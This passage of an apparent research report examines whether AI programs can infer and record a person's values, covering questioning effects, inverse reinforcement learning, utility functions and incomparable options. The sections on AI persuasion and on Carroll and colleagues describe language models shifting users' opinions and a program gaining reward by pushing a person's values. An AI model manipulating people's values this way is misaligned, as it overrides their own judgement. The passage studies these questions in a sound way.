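### Telling noise from absence

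One reply to all these experiments is that people's answers vary around a stable value, as a bathroom scale's readings vary around a person's true weight. The best evidence for this reply comes from studies of the broad goals in Schwartz's theory. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) followed 270 young adults from Rome from age 20 to 28. Those who gave a value more importance than their peers did at the start tended to do so at the end, though average importance shifted somewhat over the eight years. Bardi and colleagues (2009), in *The Structure of Intraindividual Value Change*, found a pattern in such shifts that random answering would not produce. When one value becomes more important to someone, compatible values tend to become more important too, and opposed ones less important.

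These findings are compatible with the experiments on constructed answers because the two measure different things. A questionnaire can show that for eight years Mara has cared about family more than most people do. It doesn't show how much training she would give up to live near her father, which is the kind of judgement that was unstable in the experiments. The evidence fits Fischhoff and colleagues' view that people construct specific preferences from more basic values. It fits less well with Turchin's stronger claim that there is nothing stable to describe, or with the hope that people already have an answer to every question for a program to find.

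If Mara has a settled view on a particular judgement but reports it imperfectly, her errors should go in both directions, cluster around close decisions and cancel out as she answers more often. Changing the method of questioning may bias her answers, but she should be able to correct for the bias once she notices it. If she has no view, her answers will depend on the starting point, and may then stay consistent with whatever she happened to say first. Consistent answers over time are therefore not enough to show that she has a settled view.

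A better experiment would randomly assign people to different methods, question orders or starting numbers, give them time and information to reflect, and question them again over several weeks. Because of the random assignment, the groups should hold much the same values on average. If their answers converged, that would be good evidence of underlying values that the methods had been measuring badly. If the answers still differed after everyone had reflected, the questioning would have produced at least part of them. The kidney studies could not show this, because everyone faced the same kind of paired choice. Convergence would also have to be interpreted carefully, since the groups' answers could converge because everyone heard the same advice.

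### Values that change over a life

People can sincerely hold a value when it is recorded and no longer hold it ten years later. Danaher, in *Axiological Futurism*, observes that most societies once regarded slaves and women as morally inferior to men who owned property, and that this view lost its dominance over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. He argues that even people who believe in timeless moral truths have to plan for change, because attitudes to those truths change. People may also keep an abstract value but change their idea of what it requires, as when someone committed to justice comes to think that it calls for progressive taxation. A record that listed only "justice" would still be accurate, but it would not show that change.

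Change of this kind creates a special problem when the decision itself causes it. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Her main example is having a first child. Someone deciding whether to become a parent cannot know beforehand what it will be like for her, and having the child may change her priorities. Paul concludes that a prospective parent cannot choose rationally in the usual way, by estimating how much she would value each outcome, but can still decide whether she wants to discover who she would become.

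Critics reply that we can learn a lot from other people, for instance by asking parents whether they are glad they had children. Paul answers that an average doesn't show how a particular woman will respond, and that parenthood may have changed the standard the parents judge by. The critics have a point when the change is modest. Mara can talk to nurses who moved abroad and visit the hospital before she signs. But if ten years there would make her care little about her home town, a program that uses only her present values and one that uses only her predicted future values could give different recommendations, and no fact about Mara today determines which values a program should use.

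Agnes Callard thinks that people can work toward values they do not yet fully have. In *Aspiration* (2018) she describes a student who takes a music class to learn to appreciate classical music. The student can't yet see what is good about it, but she has some sense that there is more to hear than she hears now. Callard argues that this gives her a reason to listen, though she will fully understand that reason only later. If a program measured how much she enjoys classical music now and concluded that she cares little for it, it would miss that she wants to outgrow her present taste. An accurate record would have to include what she is trying to come to value.

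When someone aspires to a value, it can be partly formed, rather than already there or made up on the spot. The student's love of music is like this, and what she does next will help determine whether it develops further. Mara's wish for further training could be similar. To find out, a program might ask whether she would still want the training if it brought no promotion, and whether she expects it to change her idea of what good nursing is.

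### When recording changes the value

Turchin's last assumption was that asking people about their values does not change them. There are good reasons to doubt this, and one applies even without AI. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for what happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version comes to dominate their decisions. For example, somebody buys a step counter to become healthier and ends up caring about the step count. A student who came to university out of curiosity starts choosing courses for the grades they will bring.

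Nguyen accepts that numbers can be useful. They are easy to compare and share, and a person may adopt one deliberately because it helps her do what she already cares about. He objects that people who let an institution's measure stand in for their values stop adjusting those values to their own lives. Mara's program could have a similar effect. Suppose it gives family a weight of 0.7 and career a weight of 0.3. These figures might start as a rough summary of a long conversation. If she consults them whenever the two conflict, her behaviour will come to match them, and the next time the program checks, the record will look more accurate than it was when the program made it.

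Choice blindness can have a similar effect. Strandberg and colleagues reported in *False beliefs and confabulation can lead to lasting changes in political attitudes* (2018) that people who accepted a false record of their own answers moved toward the false position when they answered again, and the shift was still measurable a week later. The shift was larger when people had explained the answer they supposedly gave. Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for reasons to understand why they change, but this can therefore also reinforce a mistake.

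A language model can influence people's views as they express them. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had configured to suggest text favouring one side. They were more likely to take that side in their posts, and their answers to a later survey leaned the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models instructed to persuade, on almost 77,000 people and 707 political issues, and found that a conversation could shift people's stated opinions. Neither experiment measured the effect of a neutral interviewer, which might be much smaller. To find out, researchers would have to interview people using a language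 model, compare their values with those of a control group who answered the same questions on paper, and check both groups again some weeks later.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues (2024) show why one possible solution, telling the program to act on people's values and avoid manipulating them, is hard to state precisely. Standard methods score each outcome with a fixed reward function, which represents what the person wants. In their model, the reward function can change over time, and the AI system's actions can affect how it changes. The designer then has to decide whether to score outcomes by what the person wants at the start, at the end, or at each moment along the way.

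Suppose that by Mara's present values, staying is worth 6 and going is worth 5. If the program asks its questions neutrally, she stays. If it dwells on her ambitions until staying is worth 3 to her and going is worth 9, she goes. A program that scores the outcome by the values she has when it happens gets 6 for neutral questions and 9 for pushing her, so it has an incentive to push. A program that scores everything by her starting values gets 6 for neutral questions and only 5 for pushing, so it asks neutrally. But it would also avoid helping her toward a change she would welcome, such as Callard's student learning to love music, if the new life scored lower by her starting values.

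Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining the system's goal and find that each either permits some influence people would object to or makes the system too cautious to be very useful. One cautious definition allows the system to influence a person only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values she might hold along the way. That would stop the program from pushing Mara, since going is worse by the values she started with. It would also rule out many ordinary conversations, because a friend who changes someone's mind about something important often leads her to a life she would earlier have ranked lower. A less restrictive rule has to distinguish acceptable influence from manipulation, and the reward functions do not contain that distinction. One way to supply it is to ask what Mara would value under better conditions, but someone then has to decide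 which conditions are better.

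## Inferring values from what people choose

If questions can alter Mara's values, a program might do better to watch what she does than to ask her. Economists have long worked this way. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers that made no claims about their minds. If someone buys a book when she could have bought a concert ticket for the same money, she has, in the terms he later used, revealed a preference for the book. The theory assumes only that she is consistent, so she never buys the ticket when she could afford the book. Later economists proved that if a person's purchases never conflict in this way, either directly or through a chain of other goods, some utility function fits them all.

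Amartya Sen objected that a choice reveals little until we know the reason for it. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he describes someone who will take an apple from a basket of two but leaves the apple if it is the last one. She is inconsistent by Samuelson's test, because she chooses an apple over nothing in the first case and nothing over an apple in the second. Her behaviour makes sense once we know she is following a rule of manners, but we cannot infer that rule from the two choices.

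If Mara turns down the post, her refusal could likewise come from taste, duty, habit or ignorance, since she may not know that the hospital would house her father too. A program that is supposed to formulate her values has to distinguish between these causes, though a recruiter who wants to predict how many nurses will accept can ignore them.

### Computing goals from behaviour

Computer scientists have tried to learn more from behaviour by studying long sequences of choices. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the computer works out how to collect the most reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem in 2000. In inverse reinforcement learning, the computer observes the behaviour and works out which rewards would make it rational. Econometricians had been working on nearly the same problem since the 1980s, according to Rawat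 and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Both fields usually assume that people rate their actions by a rule like this:

value of an action = its reward now + discount × expected value of the situation it leads to

The discount is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The computer searches for a reward function under which the observed actions are the best available, or nearly the best.

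Inferring values from choices can work well when people's goals are clear. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the results improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

Still, many reward functions always fit a person's choices, as Ng and Russell recognised from the start. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains why. If Mara cared about nothing, every outcome would have the same reward and no action would be a mistake, so that reward function fits whatever she does. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change her choices either. And two goals that would lead to different choices elsewhere may lead to the same choices in the situations where we see her.

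Rewards can also differ in a less obvious way. Give every situation an arbitrary number, Φ, and change the rewards like this:

new reward = old reward + discount × expected Φ of the next situation − Φ of the present one

This adds an amount when someone enters a situation and subtracts the same amount when she leaves. Over a whole course of action the changes cancel, except for the Φ of her starting point, which she can't affect. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that, under a standard model of slightly noisy choice, behaviour alone cannot narrow the rewards down any further.

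Suppose Mara signs the contract and goes abroad. The work there may be worth 5 to her and signing nothing in itself, or signing may be worth 5 and the work nothing. As long as everyone who signs goes, both accounts predict the same behaviour (ignoring the discount). But if the hospital started cancelling contracts, a program using the second account would still recommend that she sign.

More varied evidence reduces the problem. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that choices in one task can never identify the rewards, but choices across all possible tasks identify them except for a constant added to every reward, which affects no choice. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) derives conditions under which watching two agents with the same rewards is enough. These results assume that people choose rationally or err only at random, but real people also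 err in systematic ways.

### Splitting behaviour into values and a way of choosing

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption of rationality. They describe a person by a reward function, R, which contains what she values, and a planner, p, which is her way of choosing, with all its skill, bias and habit. Together the two produce her behaviour, π, meaning what she would do in every situation:

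p(R) = π

The observer wants to infer R from π. Armstrong and Mindermann make this task as easy as they can by assuming that the observer already knows π completely, so further observation would add nothing.

Even then, behaviour alone doesn't rule out any values. For any reward function, even one on which Mara wants her father to suffer, some planner would produce her actual behaviour, because a planner can ignore the rewards and always act as she does. A program that acted for her on this evidence could go badly wrong. Whatever it did, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function she might have.

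Preferring the simplest account that fits, as scientists usually do, might exclude such a contrived planner, but it doesn't exclude every absurd account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. An account that fits Mara can't be much shorter than the shortest description of π, because running its planner on its rewards recovers π. Several absurd accounts come close to this minimum, because a programmer could build them from π with a few extra lines of code. In one, Mara values nothing and just does π. In another, she gets a point for whatever π prescribes and always takes the action with the most points.

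An absurd account predicts the same behaviour as the correct one. It reverses all of Mara's rewards and pairs them with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever rewards it receives, so the two reversals cancel. It is also about as simple as the correct account, because describing it takes little more than two extra minus signs. If Mara stays and looks after her father, all of these accounts predict everything she does equally well, but a program designed to help her would have to do quite different things depending on which account it used.

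| Account of Mara | What she values | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | Her father's care | Sensibly, with ordinary mistakes | Finding him company during her shifts |
| Perverse | Her father's neglect | Against her own goals | Keeping visitors away from him |
| Creature of habit | Nothing | By doing what she always does | Nothing in particular |
| Values each act for itself | Whatever she is about to do | Perfectly | Leaving everything as it is |

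Simplicity could still select the competent account if that account were equally short and the perverse one slightly longer. But Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any sensible account will be longer than the simplest absurd ones. A sensible account has to include how far each choice falls short of the person's values, which is information that π does not contain. For instance, if an irrelevant number raises what she will pay for chocolate and for wine, the account must specify how much of each price is a mistake. People's judgements about this vary between cultures, and some people change their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Adopting any one of these judgements therefore adds information and makes the account longer.

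The argument also depends on the programming language used to measure length. Someone could design a language in which the true account is a single character and every other account is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by requiring a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which simple operations such as reversing a sign have short programs. Rejecting that requirement does not help much, because designing such a special language requires already knowing the true account.

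Looking for evidence other than behaviour is more promising. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a poker player, Alice, who has to match Bob's bet or fold. She might match it because she wants his money and judges from the cards that she will probably win, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and judges from his confident manner that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, researchers could read the code to see whether it relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. Neuroscientists might one day do something similar for people, but they would first have to know which brain activity represented the cards and which represented Bob.

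### How people manage it

People see only one another's behaviour too, yet they often work out what others want. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may have mistaken the can for tuna. If we know that he hates anchovies, we conclude that he made a mistake. We can also infer values that someone has never shown. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he does not know, would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten the cousin's health.

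On this view, people value many things because they serve more basic values, so an observer who knows someone's basic values and beliefs can calculate some of that person's other values. Suppose Mara thinks a cousin moving in would cut the chance of her father falling with nobody there from 40% to 10%, and suppose such a fall counts as −10 for her. Counting only this effect, the cousin's moving in is worth 3 to her, even if she has never thought about it. To calculate this, the observer must already know some of her values and beliefs.

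Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must start from shared "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and how they tend to err. Some are so obvious that nobody states them. One example, from *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is bad. According to the same paper, writing out a full list by hand would be far too complex.

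Philosophers had reached a similar conclusion by thinking about language. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson asked how anyone could understand a speaker of an unknown language. Suppose she utters a certain sentence whenever it rains. We need to know what she believes about the weather to work out what the sentence means, but we also need to know what her sentences mean to work out what she believes. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, was to assume that most of her beliefs are true and consistent and work out the meanings from there. He thought this assumption was necessary because if we could find no way to interpret someone as mostly right about the world, we would have no reason to credit her with beliefs at all.

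David Lewis, in a 1974 paper with the same title, came even closer to Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. One of his constraints is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of what he does. Lewis later pointed out that this is not enough, because bizarre desires can fit someone's behaviour perfectly if paired with equally bizarre beliefs. So he also required that Karl should, as far as possible, believe and want what would be reasonable for someone who had lived his life. That rules out the perverse interpretation of Mara, since nothing in her life would explain a wish to see her father neglected. Lewis was confident that the right constraints would leave only one good interpretation, and said that finding two would show that some constraints were still missing.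 But he assumed access to every physical fact about Karl, including those about his brain, while Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has only behaviour.

A computer could learn some of these assumptions as ordinary facts. It could discover from what people write about one another that nearly everyone would find the perverse account of Mara absurd. It could also learn that tired people choose differently from rested ones. But calling a tired person's choice a mistake requires a standard for what she should have chosen. This standard is easy to overlook when everybody shares it. For example, nobody thinks that the last digits of a social security number are a good reason to pay more for a keyboard. But people disagree about guilt, which would be part of Mara's values on Sotala's account and might only distort her choice on Watson's. A computer could report how many people take each side, but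 nothing one could observe in Mara's behaviour would justify letting the majority decide what she values.

The evidence premise therefore holds only with assumptions about how people choose, and at least some of these are value judgements that someone has to supply.

### How much the assumptions settle

Mathematicians can work out what an observer could learn if a given assumption were true. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this for the three models of choice that researchers use most. In the simplest, people always choose the best action. In another, as in the model from the kidney studies, they choose better actions more often:

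probability of an action ∝ exp(β × its value)

Here β measures how reliably the person chooses. Doubling all of Mara's rewards and halving β leaves her choice probabilities unchanged, so an observer can't tell whether she has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has weak preferences and chooses carefully. In the third model, people seek reward but also keep their behaviour as varied as they can.

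For all three models, Skalse and Abate found that the remaining ambiguity does no harm as long as the program uses the inferred rewards in the environment where it learned them, but may do harm in a new one, as when the hospital starts cancelling contracts. They also found that a program that is slightly wrong about how much someone discounts the future, or about what her actions lead to, can be very wrong about what she values. This matters because, they say, no model of human choice will ever be completely accurate.

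If the observer knows what kind of mistakes people make, the mistakes can even be informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so her movements don't show her preference. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, showing which one she prefers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proves that a finite number of imperfect people can be enough to rule out every badly wrong reward function, but the proof requires, among other conditions, a known limit on how far each person falls short of the best behaviour. If the observer doesn't know about a bias, it may be impossible to detect. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that someone who misperceives her rewards can choose each option with exactly the same probability as an unbiased person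 with different rewards.

Explicit assumptions do not always produce a single answer. *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (2020) describes an artificial agent that tried to estimate people's values and norms in a simple setting. The agent had a model of both and searched the possibilities exhaustively, but some ambiguity remained. Counterfactual questions about what people would do in other circumstances helped reduce it.

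### Adding words to choices

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies if the program asks Mara questions. What she says is part of her behaviour, and the perverse Mara would also say that she loves her father. Her words help only if the program assumes that people usually mean what they say. Most people would grant that assumption, and it gives the program a great deal of new evidence.

Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, tried to measure the benefit. They used a 2020 survey in which 1,376 people advised the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân on energy policy. Each participant divided 100 points among six options, such as having the municipality take the lead or leaving matters to the market, and could explain their choices in writing. 876 participants wrote a total of 3,229 explanations. Four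 annotators had marked the values they found in the explanations, and the researchers kept the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

They then compared five ways of ranking the five values for each participant.

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Choices only | Adds up the points a participant gave to the options for which each value is relevant |
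| Reasons only | Counts how often the participant's explanations mention each value |
| Tie-breaking | Ranks by choices and uses the explanations to settle ties |
| Reasons over choices | If an explanation mentions a low-ranked value, stops counting that option toward higher-ranked values it does not mention, then ranks again |
| Comparing reasons | Makes similar deletions when explanations for different options conflict |

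They also tested a combined method that first compared reasons, then prioritized reasons over choices, then broke ties. They counted a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 explanations across all participants linked the two.

To test the methods, two evaluators read participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. In 281 of the 1,047 judgements, the evaluator answered "I do not know". Both evaluators gave a definite answer on 269 comparisons and agreed on 122 of them (45%). On those 122, the combined method matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as the method that used only choices. The method that used only reasons did almost as well as the combined method, and the one that compared reasons did slightly worse than the one that used only choices.

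The improvement is probably real, but the figure of 2.64 exaggerates how much the participants' explanations add. Cost-effectiveness counted as relevant to all six options, so the choices-only method gave it the full 100 points for every participant and always ranked it first or joint first. A better way of linking options to values would have made choices more informative. The evaluators had also read the explanations, which favours methods that use them, and nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right. The two evaluators' low agreement is another reason for caution, since they were informed, shared assumptions and had read the same texts. However, the researchers had picked comparisons on which their methods gave different results, and these may have been unusually hard.

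The second part of the study dealt with whom to ask when choices and reasons conflict. Liscio and colleagues trained a language model to recognise values in the explanations, starting with those of 10% of the available participants. In each round, the program selected another 5%, those whose ranking from choices differed most from their ranking from reasons, and received the correct labels for their explanations. These labels stood in for participants' own answers about what they meant, but they came from the annotators' earlier work, and nobody contacted the participants.

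This strategy did no better than picking participants at random or picking the texts the model was least certain about. Large conflicts were common in the data, so they did little to identify the people most worth asking. The strategy also tended to select people who had written little, because their reasons left most of the values tied. The experiment tested only an order for collecting labels, so how much a program would learn from asking people about their own conflicts is still unknown.

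When a person's choices seem to conflict with her stated reasons, the right question to ask her depends on the cause. Mara says that family comes first, but she applied for a job abroad. If the program has misread her, she can correct it. If it has read her correctly, she is being inconsistent, and Liscio and colleagues would invite her to reflect and then change her choice or add to her reasons. Until she does, their best methods give priority to her reasons. Following Scheffler, they expect what people value to appear in the reasons they give. An economist would be more inclined to infer Mara's values from her decision to apply.

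Suppose Mara says she applied for the post to pay for her father's care. The program would then stop counting the application as evidence that she values her career. That would be correct if her explanation is sincere, but a mistake if it is an excuse she half believes. Her application and explanation fit both possibilities, so the program could ask whether she would still want the post if her present hospital offered her the same salary.

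## Values as numbers, and options that cannot be ranked

Even if the program has asked Mara good questions and made sensible assumptions about what her answers mean, it still has to write the result down. According to the format premise, some explicit structure can do this without losing what matters in her values. The structure with the most developed theory assigns a number to each option.

### What a utility function records

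Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that such numbers exist if someone's preferences between gambles meet certain conditions. Textbooks now usually list four:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C, and the same goes for indifference.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
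- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still does when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead.

If her preferences meet these conditions, we can give every outcome a number, called its utility, so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average utility.

For Mara, the program might assign 100 to going abroad while her father stays well, and 0 to going abroad and having him fall ill alone. She would then state what chance of his staying well would make going exactly as attractive as staying at home. If she says 70%, staying gets a utility of 70, because a 70% chance of 100 and a 30% chance of 0 average 70. The program can then predict that she will go if she thinks the chance is higher than 70%.

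Mara's 70 is not comparable with a 70 for her father, because the zero and unit of each person's scale are arbitrary and their separate choices between gambles don't show how the two scales match. Her utility would also be 70 whether love or guilt kept her at home. The theorem derives the numbers from her preferences, so it would be circular to tell her that she should prefer staying because its utility is higher. A utility function can only extend her existing preferences to new gambles.

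People often break the independence condition, as in an example the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer a certain million to a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No utility function fits both preferences, because the two problems differ only in an 89% chance of a million, which both options include in the first problem and neither includes in the second. A defender of the theory can say that these people have made a mistake they might correct once they see it. That defence is less convincing for completeness, which von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted, because someone who cannot rank two very different lives has not obviously made a mistake.

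### Adding up scores

Few people can give a whole way of life a number, so decision analysts break the task into parts. The standard work is *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), by Howard Raiffa and Ralph Keeney, who later helped run the West German value forums. In its simplest method, a person scores each option on several criteria and gives each criterion a weight:

value of an option = Σ (weight of criterion) × (score on criterion)

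Suppose that Mara's criteria are income, career and her father's care, and that she scores both options from 0 to 100.

| | Income | Career | Care | Total with weights 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | Total with weights 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going abroad | 90 | 80 | 20 | 59 | 65.5 |
| Staying | 40 | 50 | 90 | 63 | 58.5 |

Moving a tenth of the weight from care to the other two criteria reverses the result. If income and career always get equal weights, going abroad scores higher whenever care gets less than about 0.36. Mara can see from this that her decision depends on how much weight she gives her father's care. But the experiments on prices and kidneys give little reason to think that she has a weight for it that is exact to a few hundredths. A program that reported only "staying: 63, going: 59" would hide how much the result depended on that weight.

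Adding up scores also requires that how much of one criterion Mara would trade for another does not depend on how she is doing on the rest. This is probably false for her. If her father were badly looked after, extra income could pay for a carer, so she would give up more of her career for money than if he were well looked after. Keeney and Raiffa suggest redefining the criteria or adding terms for how they interact. Mara could count the money she would spend on a carer under care, and only the rest under income. For gambles the condition is stricter. She must care only about the chances of each score on each criterion, not about which scores occur together.

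The weights have meaning only relative to the scales. Mara's weight of 0.40 on care measures how much going from 0 to 100 on care matters to her, compared with going from 0 to 100 on income or career, not how much she loves her father. If the program redefined 100 on the income scale as a millionaire's salary, the weight on income would have to rise. People asked "How important is family to you?" usually have no such range in mind, so their answers cannot serve as weights.

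### Learning the scores and the weights

A computer can also estimate the scores and weights from simpler answers. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a value means in a particular setting from how important it is to someone. People compare two courses of action, saying which one serves each value better and which one they prefer overall. The program learns a scoring rule, assumed to be the same for everyone, from the answers about each value, and weights that add up to 1 from the overall preferences. It groups people with similar weights and works out how someone with each group's weights would act. People then answer questions about the resulting behaviour, because scores that fit the old comparisons may fail on new ones.

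The researchers tested the program in two simulated settings, one with 15 artificial firefighters who balanced professional practice against saving lives at all costs, and one with 28 artificial drivers who balanced reaching their destination against safety and comfort. On comparisons held back from training, the weights of an agent's group matched that agent's overall preference 97% of the time for firefighters and 91% for drivers. An earlier version that asked no follow-up questions reached 92% and 77%. The program was least accurate on the meaning of comfort, where its scores gave the right answer 75% of the time.

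It usually found four groups of firefighters, although the researchers had given them five sets of weights. It found between four and six groups of drivers, although they had 14 sets. A group's weights can therefore predict its members' choices quite well even if some members, or perhaps all of them, have different weights.

The researchers gave the agents exact weights and shared meanings, so the experiment could not show whether people have them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues defend the assumption of shared meanings by pointing to fields such as medicine, where people largely agree on what the relevant values mean. But Mara and her father might agree that his care matters a great deal and still disagree about whether a visiting nurse counts as good care. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), which introduced an earlier form of the method, uses weighted sums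 partly because they are simple and easy to interpret.

A program can also predict choices well with the wrong weights. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) simulated drivers on part of Shanghai's road network who cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. A program used comparisons to learn what each value meant and the drivers' routes to learn the weights. One driver's true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency. The program estimated 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447, and with these weights it chose the same routes as the driver. Faster roads in the simulation also saved fuel, so the program could not tell from the routes whether the driver wanted to save time or fuel. The error is harmless in a navigation app but serious in a formulation of the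 driver's values, because it attributes to the driver a concern for the environment that the driver does not have.

### Ratios between pairs

A single scale also handles uncertainty badly. Ozzie Gooen's Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) gives the example of someone who estimates that $1 brings an average person between 0.001 and 100 minutes of healthy life, and that $5 brings between 0.005 and 500. A program that stored only these two ranges might conclude that $1 has a one-in-three chance of being worth more than $5. The ranges are wide because nobody knows how money converts into health. That unknown affects both amounts equally, but the program has not recorded this.

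Gooen's alternative is a relative value function, which takes any two items and returns a probability distribution for the ratio of their values. Someone might estimate that $5 is 4.8 to 5 times as valuable as $1, and that a 0.005% chance of death is 4.9 to 5 times as bad as a 0.001% chance. The same person might value avoiding the smaller risk at anywhere from $10 to $100,000. Comparisons between similar things stay precise even when comparisons between different things are very uncertain. A programmer can write down a few relationships and let the computer work out the rest. People who disagree about whether work on climate change matters more than work on nuclear risk may still agree on many of the ratios within each field.

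QURI acknowledges that the format has limits. A single ratio works poorly when one of the items might be worth nothing or do harm, though storing a pair of linked distributions helps. Every item also needs a clear alternative, since the value of electing a candidate, for example, depends on who would win otherwise. Like other cost-benefit methods, the format usually works with a narrow notion of value.

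For Mara, the program could record that a slightly higher salary is slightly better, and that her training is worth between a third and three times as much as her father's care. The wide range would express uncertainty about the ratio, which assumes that a ratio exists. If it does, further thought or better questions might narrow the range. Some philosophers believe that no such ratio exists in cases like hers.

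### Neither better, worse nor equal

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin rejected the idea that we can grade all values on one scale. He thought it falsified what we know about ourselves as free agents and turned moral decisions into something a slide rule could in principle work out. Joseph Raz made Berlin's objection more precise in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he discussed pairs of options that are not equally good even though neither is better. This report calls such options incomparable, though some philosophers prefer "incommensurable" and others use "incomparable" more narrowly.

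Raz also argued that refusing certain comparisons is part of having certain relationships. Many people would spend a month away from their spouse to earn money, but would be indignant if someone offered to pay them just to be away. Raz thought this indignation shows something about what marriage is to them, though an economist might say that they have a price in both cases and dislike admitting it. If Raz is right, asking Mara what salary would compensate her for leaving her father may misdescribe her relationship with him, whatever figure she gives.

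The most common argument that some options are incomparable is the small-improvement argument. Suppose the hospital raises its offer, so the income score for going abroad rises from 90 to 92 and nothing else changes.

1. Neither the old offer nor staying is better than the other.
2. The new offer is better than the old one.
3. The new offer is still not better than staying.
4. If the old offer and staying were equally good, anything better than the old offer would also be better than staying.

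Premises 2, 3 and 4 imply that the old offer and staying are not equally good, and by premise 1, neither is better.

No single set of weights can produce this pattern. If Mara's weights give the old offer and staying the same total, two extra points of income break the tie, contrary to premise 3. If the totals differ, one option is better, contrary to premise 1. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) concludes that AI agents that rank options by a weighted total cannot recognise such hard choices, because the method assumes completeness.

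Programmers sometimes avoid weights by listing every option that no other option matches or beats on every criterion. Wang argues that this doesn't identify hard choices either. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be on such a list, since the cake tastes better, but nobody would find the choice hard.

Someone who believes in a complete ranking will probably reject premise 1 or 3, because one option may be better even if Mara can't tell which. Wang replies with Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Even if the student had known exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him, the choice would still have been hard. The example makes it unlikely that ignorance of the facts is the whole difficulty. But the student might still not have known how the two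 values compare, and a minority of philosophers hold that hard choices always result from ignorance of some kind.

A program could gather some evidence about why Mara is undecided by changing the size of the improvement. If a few extra points of income settled the matter, she was probably close to indifferent. If she remained undecided after both a large rise and a large cut, she probably wasn't. Her options might then be incomparable, or she might have a ranking but be very unsure of it, and her answers alone would not show which.

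### Vagueness and parity

John Broome explains such cases by the vagueness of the word "better". His essay "Is Incommensurability Vagueness?" (1997) considers options in a row, which here could be job offers ranging from a miserable salary to an enormous one. Staying is clearly better than the first offer and clearly worse than the last. For some offers in between, it is neither true nor false that they are better than staying, just as, for some men, it is neither true nor false that they are bald. On this view premise 3 is too strong, because we can say only that the new offer is not clearly better than staying.

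Broome argues against the alternative view, that for some offers it is plainly false that either the offer or staying is better. The range of such offers would presumably have blurred edges. Near the upper edge there would be an offer for which staying is definitely not better, but it is unsettled whether the offer is better. Broome holds that the offer must then be better, because it has some claim to be better and staying has none. But then nothing was unsettled, and the range must have sharp edges, which is hard to believe. The argument depends on his principle that a partial claim beats no claim, and critics such as Erik Carlson have disputed it.

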